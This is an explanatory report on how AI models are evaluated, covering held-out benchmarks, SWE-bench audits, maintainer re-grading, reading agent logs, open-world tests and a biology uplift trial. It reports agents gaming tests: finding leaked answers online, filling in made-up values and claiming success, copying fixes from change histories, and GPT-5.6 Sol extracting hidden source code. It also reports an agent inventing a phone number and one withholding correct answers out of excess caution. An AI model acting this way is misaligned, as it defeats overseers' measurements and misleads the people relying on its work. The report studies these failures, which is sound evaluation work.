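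The researchers tested GPT-4o, Qwen with and without its thinking mode, OLMo, and a Llama model without chat training, and collected 50 outputs per rule from each. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed the instructions, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly.

None of these was a frontier model in 2026, so the study doesn't show how well the best models would do. It also included no older benchmark for comparison, so it doesn't show whether such tasks would change a ranking. The researchers didn't need either result to support their claim, because a few clear successes are enough to refute the idea that models can never go beyond superficial patterns. Failures would have been harder to interpret. A model could fail the kiwi problems because it reasoned badly, or because it sensibly assumed that a customer who mentions small kiwis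 wants them left out.

### DeepSeek V4 and the held-out tests

In the cases with an older benchmark for comparison, new questions changed models' estimated performance much more than their ranking. The main exception is the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek's own results put it roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of NIST, tested the model in April 2026 and judged it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

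CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick those on which DeepSeek did badly. The only two held-out benchmarks were PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning with visual puzzles. CAISI also built CTF-Archive-Diamond, a cybersecurity test, but used challenges from a public platform.

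| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
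| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench, held out | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2, held out | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |

On the first six benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 averages 88% and Opus 4.6 averages 87%. On the two held-out tests, DeepSeek is 16 and 17 points behind. Opus 4.6 is about 200 points ahead in CAISI's combined rating, which weights the five subject areas equally. On CAISI's scale, that lead gives Opus three times the odds of solving a given task. A faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the gap, because CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond.

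I doubt that training for the public benchmarks fully explains why DeepSeek V4 falls further behind Opus 4.6 on the held-out tests. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, is also close to Opus 4.6 on the first six benchmarks and far behind on PortBench. DeepSeek V4 leads GPT-5.4 mini by one point on SWE-bench Verified and by three on PortBench, so the held-out software test gives no evidence that DeepSeek's public score was more inflated than OpenAI's. The gap in cybersecurity is also about as large as the gaps on the held-out tests, although the cybersecurity challenges were public.

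The public benchmarks showed so little difference partly because several were close to saturation, with most scores above 90%. The held-out tests also cover different skills from the mathematics and science benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is the nearest public counterpart to PortBench, but it tests bug fixing rather than rewriting a whole tool, and some of its items are flawed. DeepSeek had also chosen which benchmarks to report, which could make its model look stronger even without overfitting. To find out how much overfitting contributed, CAISI would need a test like GSM1K, with new questions matched in subject and difficulty to a benchmark on which DeepSeek did well.

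Whatever caused the gap, a buyer would still have learned from the evaluation that DeepSeek V4 and Opus 4.6 were not equally good at rewriting software, even though the public scores suggested that the two models were about equally good. A small team could also detect a gap this large. With 100 right-or-wrong questions and the assumptions used earlier, the insurance testers would detect a difference like the one on PortBench about nine times in ten, but a difference like the five points on SWE-bench Verified only about one time in five.

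## Re-grading SWE-bench and reading agent logs

Evaluators can also keep a standard benchmark's questions and check its answer key, ask people to grade the answers again, or read the logs. This usually takes less work than building a test, because the tasks already exist and often the models' answers do too. In the best-documented cases, it sharply lowered estimates of how well models perform and exposed failures that weren't visible in the scores. Several of these cases involve SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks. On one of them, SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 scored only five points below Opus 4.6.

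### How SWE-bench scores a patch

The tasks in SWE-bench, released in 2023, come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task begins with an issue, which is a report of a bug or a missing feature. A programmer has already resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code that usually includes new tests. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests, and has to write its own change, known as a patch.

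The benchmark's software applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The other set passed both before and after the original fix, so a failure there means the patch has broken something else. The model solves a task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

This scoring takes little effort and no human judgement, but programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix. A patch that resolves the issue another way may fail them, and a patch that passes may still cause problems the tests don't detect. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, with three engineers per task, and found many of them faulty. It kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

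### OpenAI's two audits

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

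They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct patch didn't need. One task requires a tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so a working patch fails if it uses a different one. In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one pull request had fixed three issues in a mathematics library, but the task description included only one. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

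The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that were difficult for a model. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, though the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit may include more. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

However, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These add 6.2 points to its score, slightly more than the field's progress over the previous six months. One of the tasks requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, and each could reproduce an original fix or details of a task description. This kind of contamination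 helps more when tests are strict, because a model that remembers the original fix also knows which names the tests expect.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains how it audited those tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the project's code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks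 were broken.

Both counts could be too low, since nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter let through. But the engineers' count could also be somewhat high, because they had access to the filter's analysis before choosing a label. The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's audit of the full set, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it also includes tasks whose tests are too lenient.

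The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but by OpenAI's counts only 482 to 531 are sound. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks. It could have passed some because their tests were lenient, and others through lucky guesses or memorised fixes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' change histories.

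### Patches graded by project maintainers

OpenAI was mainly concerned with correct patches that fail the tests. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, examines patches that pass. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

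METR took patches by five models from Epoch AI's collection of test results, so it didn't have to run any models itself. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, including 265 that had passed the tests. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

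The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged into their code, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate would become an adjusted score of 50%. Before this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 34.9 percentage points below the automated tests' scores. After it, the gap was 24.2 points, and METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. The two gaps imply that the maintainers accepted about four in ten of the models' passing patches.

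The adjustment is approximate. The 68% figure comes from only 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR left out of its margins of error. Even if the true figure were 55%, near the bottom of the 95% interval, the gap would still be about 16 points. The comparison with human patches is also uneven, because the human programmers could respond to feedback before the projects merged their work, while each model had one attempt. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of better patches.

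Some patches broke other code or didn't resolve the issue at all. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate, but more of its rejected patches had only quality problems. The automated score doesn't measure these differences.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

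| Model | Time horizon, automated tests | Time horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the automated tests but level with the oldest model by the maintainers' decisions. This is only weak evidence that re-grading changes the order, because SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length to give precise time horizons. METR is confident only that the automated tests greatly overstate time horizons. Newer models might also do better, since the newest in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

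METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 failed patches on 27 tasks and found one task where a valid patch had failed. This result is hard to compare with OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks because OpenAI had selected tasks that a model often failed, while METR's sample was small and not random. One task in 27 is also compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. The two studies show that the same benchmark can fail good patches and pass bad ones, and that these errors do not necessarily cancel out.

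The insurance testers could copy METR's approach by giving the models' replies to experienced customer service staff and asking which ones they would send. They should mix in some old replies written by people, unlabelled. The maintainers in METR's study rejected a third of the patches their own projects had already merged, and without that comparison METR would have blamed the models for all of the rejections.

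### Reading what agents did

Re-grading the final answer doesn't show how a model arrived at it. This matters most for agents, which may search websites, run programs and make purchases before they finish. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. They completed 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. Before they built shared software for the project, setting up one benchmark could take a person-week. They still ran most combinations of model and benchmark only once, because repeating them to measure the uncertainty would have cost too much.

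The researchers analysed 2,184 logs from four of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to check logs against written criteria. They started with simple questions, such as whether the agent had broken an instruction or taken a shortcut, and refined the wording as they went.

Some agents had earned points without doing the task. AssistantBench asks for information that takes a long web search to find, but in eight cases an agent found the benchmark's answers online, either in the published dataset or in a research paper. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce a paper's results by running its code, but some agents filled in plausible values instead. One inserted "reasonable" constants into a script and claimed success.

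Other agents lost points for following instructions. AssistantBench includes an instruction not to guess, so Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it wasn't sure it had enough evidence. A tester who saw only the score might have concluded that the model was poor at searching.

Reading the logs also helps evaluators tell harmless failures from expensive ones. In TAU-bench Airline, an agent changes and books flights for simulated customers. One customer had a budget of $1,000, and Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method. Another agent refunded $200 when the rules allowed $100. Kapoor and colleagues point out that benchmarks can give an agent that makes such a mistake the same score of zero as an agent that does nothing. The difference would matter a great deal to an insurer deciding whether to let an assistant approve claims.

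These mistakes come from runs that the researchers later excluded. The runs used the official TAU-bench agent, which gives the model a few worked examples before each task. After spending about $1,000 on runs, the researchers learned from the logs that the examples included test items. The leak made the scores meaningless, but the agents still made the wrong payments, so the logs are evidence that such errors happen. They don't establish how often an agent without the leaked examples would make them.

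Logs are less informative about causes. Kapoor and colleagues found that a technical obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, came up in roughly 40% of failed tasks. On AssistantBench, the rate was 56% for failures and 2% for successes, but the criterion for that benchmark flagged runs that had crashed before giving a final answer, so it would rarely flag a success. Agents that checked their own work succeeded more often, but tasks that are easy to check may also be easier to solve. The researchers couldn't afford to test whether an error had caused a failure, which would have meant returning to the moment before the error, correcting it and letting the agent continue.

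Government testers also read logs. The UK's AI Security Institute studied nine models on 71 of its private cybersecurity tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times, which produced 6,390 logs. The institute reports that reading logs has helped it catch problems that would undermine its claims about what agents can do, and learn more about how agents approach tasks and where they fail. In the US, CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes AI tools that CAISI built to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations.

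### Leaked answers on BrowseComp

Reading logs can reveal a surprising behaviour even when the score hardly changes. Anthropic has described how Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. This is an example of evaluation awareness. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic corrected the score after a better detection method found three more answers that the model had reached in an unintended way. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%, too little to affect most rankings.

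When several copies of Opus 4.6 worked together, the new method flagged 11 answers. This time, Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions, and the model got eight right. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, Anthropic reports that five of 11 flagged answers were still correct after a rerun. A model that uses a leaked answer may therefore have been able to find it without the leak, so marking all such runs as failures can underestimate the model's ability.

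### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

How cheating was treated made far more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tested the model on its own suite of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

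To calculate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. It can be written as

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats in four and fails in two. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40%, so the time horizon is probably below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is well above 16 hours. The evaluator then has to extend the curve beyond the data if the suite has no tasks longer than 16 hours. The table shows this made-up example next to METR's actual estimates.

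| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 4 of 10 (40%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 4 of 6 (67%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 8 of 10 (80%) | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if you want to know how much usable work a model will produce. But the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, as Opus 4.6 did when Anthropic blocked the leaks. Counting every cheating run as a success can credit the model with tasks it couldn't have solved honestly. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and models may be more likely to cheat on tasks they find hard.

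The choice also affects the ranking. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer, while at 270 hours it would be far ahead of Opus. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on scores from other benchmarks that OpenAI had shared. In this case, ordinary benchmark scores helped settle a capability question that METR's own tasks had left open.

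The logs were more useful as evidence of the model's behaviour. In them, METR found that the model cheated often and reasoned a good deal about the test environment. METR cautions that the rate of cheating also depends on the prompts and the wording of the tasks, so it may differ in ordinary use. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

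### Slow reading, missed cases and old scores

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that many of the AI Security Institute's logs were over 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one log of that length takes 40 minutes to read, and 100 take about 67 hours, which would fill most of the two weeks that one insurance tester has. Replies to customers are much shorter, so the team could read several hundred of them in a few days. If the company wanted to test an agent that handles claims from start to finish, the team would probably need a language model to do most of the reading.

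Automated reading misses cases, and evaluators often don't know how many. Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of the logs that Docent flagged under three of their criteria and found that 87% to 100% of the flags were right, but they did not check how many cases it missed. Anthropic's first detection method missed at least three unintended solutions by Opus 4.6 and nine by Sonnet 4.6. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

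Evaluators can estimate how many cases the tool missed by reading a random sample of the logs it did not flag. If they read 50 and find none, up to about 6% of the unflagged logs could still contain a case, or as many as 60 in 1,000.

Finding a fault in a benchmark doesn't correct the scores already published. An evaluator can leave out the broken tasks, but the new score then can't be compared with the old ones. Only the benchmark's owners can fix this for everyone, by releasing a new version. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes faults that its auditor reported to the owners without getting a reply. A new version may also have faults, as SWE-bench Verified did even though three engineers had reviewed every task.

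Evaluators who keep models' answers can re-grade them with corrected tests without running the models again. METR could re-grade old patches because Epoch AI had saved them, and Kapoor and colleagues have published all their logs so that others can study them. But if a correction changes the instructions given to a model, it is no longer fair to grade its old answers, and the evaluator has to run the model again.

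## One-off tests in real settings

Even with a corrected answer key, a benchmark is limited to tasks that are cheap enough to run many times and precise enough to score automatically. Some evaluators therefore give a model one long task in the real world and study closely what it does. Others measure how much more people achieve with a model's help. Three such tests published in 2026 revealed abilities and failures that benchmark scores had not, but none could show which model was better.

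### Five criteria for an open-world evaluation

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-world evaluation" for a long, messy, real-world task that evaluators assess by studying one or a few runs in depth. The table compares a typical benchmark with an open-world evaluation on the paper's five criteria.

| Criterion | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
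|---|---|---|
| Openness | Sealed test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many connected steps |
| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the environment | Allowed when an obstacle has nothing to do with the ability under test |
| Method of evaluation | An average score over many runs | Close reading of the logs |

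An open-world evaluation doesn't have to meet all five. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The agents worked in a sealed environment, but the project still counts because it was a single long task with human help and a qualitative assessment. The insurance testers could run an open-world evaluation by letting their assistant handle one real claim from the first email to the payment. An employee would approve the payment, and someone would read the whole log.

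Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Overfitting can inflate a score, since developers can train a model on any task precise enough for a benchmark. A score may be too low if a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, stops an agent that could have done the rest of the task. In an open-world evaluation, a person can solve the CAPTCHA and let the agent continue. The evaluator then learns what the agent can do under good conditions, and companies and governments get some warning before the ability becomes cheap and common.

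### Publishing an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first one, they asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench had already shown that agents could write software. But to publish an app, a developer also has to set up signing certificates, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and deal with its reviewers. Evaluators had focused much less on whether agents could do these things.

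The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, software that lets a model work for days and operate a computer. The researchers gave it a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. They told it that this was an evaluation and that they would count avoidable requests for help. The set-up took about eight person-hours and $50 in model fees. The researchers first did two dry runs, which stopped before the submission to Apple, and fixed the problems they found.

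The agent then took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only about $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on having the agent check every five minutes whether Apple had replied.

The researchers had to step in five times. Four of these were due to a crash in OpenClaw or to Apple's rules, one of which stops software from approving its own login. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details that the researchers had given it earlier. The agent also made the error of inventing a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, but this didn't require the researchers to step in.

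A coding benchmark would have tested little more than whether the app worked. Apple's review covered more, but it also ended in a pass or a fail. The app passed with a false phone number, a sound switch that did nothing and a badly formatted screenshot. The researchers found the false number only when they reviewed the logs. An agent that makes up a phone number would worry anyone who wants one to fill in forms, especially since this agent had asked for help with the login details. But a single case can't show how often this happens, and the researchers suspect that they encouraged it by saying they would count requests for help.

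The logs also helped explain the problem with the login details. When the agent asked for help, a team member suggested reusing the old login details. The agent then found a stored key that let it keep checking the app's status. It could evidently get access but had lost track of what it already had, which Kapoor and colleagues describe as a memory problem. A one-hour task might never have exposed this problem.

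Partway through the wait, the agent also cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3 without being asked. It did this by keeping shorter notes and handing the checks to subagents, helper agents that had less text to read. At the old rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the test didn't show how the agent would handle a rejection. A benchmark designer could have written a rejection into the task. The researchers told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them, because a spammer could use the same set-up to submit thousands of apps.

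### Why one run can't rank models

Kapoor and colleagues list seven limits of open-world evaluations. For anyone choosing between models, the most important is that these tests can't rank them. If two agents would each get an app published in half of their attempts, and each tries once, there is a 50% chance that only one succeeds, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that it is better. If the true success rates were 80% and 50%, the evaluator would need about 40 runs of each agent to detect the difference four times in five. Those 80 runs would cost $80,000 at $1,000 each.

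A single run is also a poor guide to how often an agent succeeds. With 95% confidence, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. The researchers recommend that evaluators with enough resources also report the success rate for a given budget, or the results of repeated attempts.

Nobody can repeat a run exactly, and comparisons between years are unreliable because later agents may find accounts of earlier attempts online. Judging the result can take an expert a long time. The logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so evaluators will probably miss things.

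Human help also makes it harder to say what the agent achieved. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, an essay version of the paper, describes an experiment by Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators. They asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and cheated when they worked alone, but one, Claude Code, succeeded with human guidance. The experiment is evidence that the agent can do the work with an expert's help, but not that it can replace the expert.

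Evaluators can also cause confusion by not saying what they are measuring. Carlini's compiler cost about $20,000 to build and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Users complained that it couldn't compile "hello world", a very simple program, without extra work. Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply because the project hadn't specified its target. It was impressive as a test of whether agents can work productively for a long time, but less so as a piece of software.

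### Research questions with unpublished answers

The CRUX team later tested whether agents can do AI research. On most research benchmarks, an agent has to improve a fixed measure, such as how fast a small language model trains. Agents have beaten human experts at some of these tasks, but researchers also have to decide which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle them and when to start over.

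Some developers have tested AI agents by submitting papers the agents wrote to conferences. But reviewers are inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead took questions from two papers under submission to NeurIPS and not yet public. One was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that researchers control by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is becoming less accurate because the data have changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 for model fees and additional credit for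 computing. The papers' authors then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't have memorised the findings or looked them up, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team had wanted to run such a test for two years but was anxious to get the method right.

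The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. On the second question, the agent had tried a few warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "highly non-scientific".

The agents did nearly all of the engineering, though. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and got past every technical obstacle except a bug in OpenClaw. In an earlier survey of twelve collaborators, nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. The rejections were less surprising, because the collaborators' median estimate of the chance of a weak acceptance or better was 30%.

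The logs showed many signs of where the research had gone wrong. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but they responded by adding caveats instead of trying something new. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, so the conference could have rejected them without a review.

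The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the questions. Some of the researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. But the page limit is objective, and the AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human ones.

The small sample is a bigger weakness, since two questions can't represent all of AI research. The researchers also disagree about what caused the failures. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame faulty reasoning or a tendency to fixate on an early idea. The agents had to submit a paper whatever happened, which may have pushed one of them towards a negative result.

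To check whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, the team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, Codex. This agent also ran weak experiments and made no new contribution. Unlike the others, it spent its $3,000 too quickly, running out in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. The team gives no review scores for this run.

Other researchers have tried to make such evaluations larger and more standard. *Into the Unknown* (2026) grades agents' work on open scientific problems with rubrics written in advance. The grades matched the experts' view in all 41 judgements of whether a paper had followed its assigned direction. But the rubrics missed many of the experts' criticisms, especially those that required subjective judgement, and they missed more in the papers that experts commented on most.

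*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares agents' ideas, experiment designs and write-ups with those in 152 conference papers, a far bigger sample than two shadow evaluations. But grading agents on how closely they resemble human researchers could penalize them for good ideas that the humans didn't have.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biology benchmarks test what a model knows, but governments worried about biological weapons also want to know whether a model would help a beginner do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that frontier models had outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. They ran a randomised trial to test whether this translated into practical help.

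Researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

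The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

The comparison is too imprecise to show that the models were useless, because only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut a participant's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of a 6.6% success rate, they would have needed at least 250 people in each group.

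The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The pooled estimate is more informative and makes a very large effect unlikely. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and the interval is still consistent with no effect.

Participants with models did better on several other measures. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping living cells healthy, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across the tasks, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, a pattern that data on who finished would not have shown.

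The researchers offer two explanations for the gap between the benchmark and laboratory results. One is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. In the molecular cloning task, models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models made their first requests sooner than the internet group but asked for the right materials about as often. The other is that participants didn't use the models as well as they could have, and 40% of those who had them never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more were no more successful at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching.

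The trial contradicts the benchmarks less than it might seem to. A model can answer experts' questions very well and still be of limited use to a beginner in a laboratory. In a related survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. Both figures were far too high, so the respondents underestimated how hard the tasks were. But their predictions imply that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside both of the trial's intervals, so the trial couldn't rule out that relative benefit.

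### What the tests cost and how quickly the answers aged

The three tests differed enormously in cost.

| | iPhone app | Research questions | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 45 minutes of work, ten days of waiting | Up to six days per question | Eight weeks |
| Main cost | Eight person-hours of set-up and about $1,050 | Over $1,000 in model fees per question, plus expert reviews | More than 20,000 hours of participants' time |
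| Sample | One run | Two graded runs | 153 people |
| Models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | The best models of mid-2025 |

The iPhone test provided a lot of information for its price because one success was enough to show that an agent could publish an app. That finding will also stay accurate, since later models will probably be able to publish apps too, and for less money. The laboratory trial had to measure the size of an effect, which took far more people and time and still produced an imprecise estimate.

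Evidence of failure goes out of date faster, because it applies only to the models that failed. When Kirgis and colleagues published their results, they were already planning to repeat the test with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. In Anthropic's experiments with a shop run by Claude, an early version lost nearly all its revenue, while a later one reported a profit every week, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Staff at the Wall Street Journal could still talk the later version into giving everything away.

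Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. Participants had mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last few weeks. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Some of what they learned about running such a trial should stay useful for longer than the result itself. The next team can expect only about one novice in 15 to finish without a model, and can measure progress step by step from the start.

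The insurance testers could run something like the iPhone test. They could have the assistant handle three or four real claims, watch for invented details and lost documents, and fix their own set-up after a dry run. They would still need benchmark scores or a larger set of questions to choose between the two models. A randomised trial with customers would tell them more about how useful the assistant is, but they would have to decide about the new model long before the trial finished.

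## Behaviour tests written by AI models

Estimating how often agents invent details, as one did with a phone number in the iPhone test, requires many situations in which a model could do so, and the resulting conversations have to be graded. Evaluators used to do most of this by hand. Language models can now write the situations, play the people in them and grade the results, so a test of a new behaviour may take days or even minutes to build.

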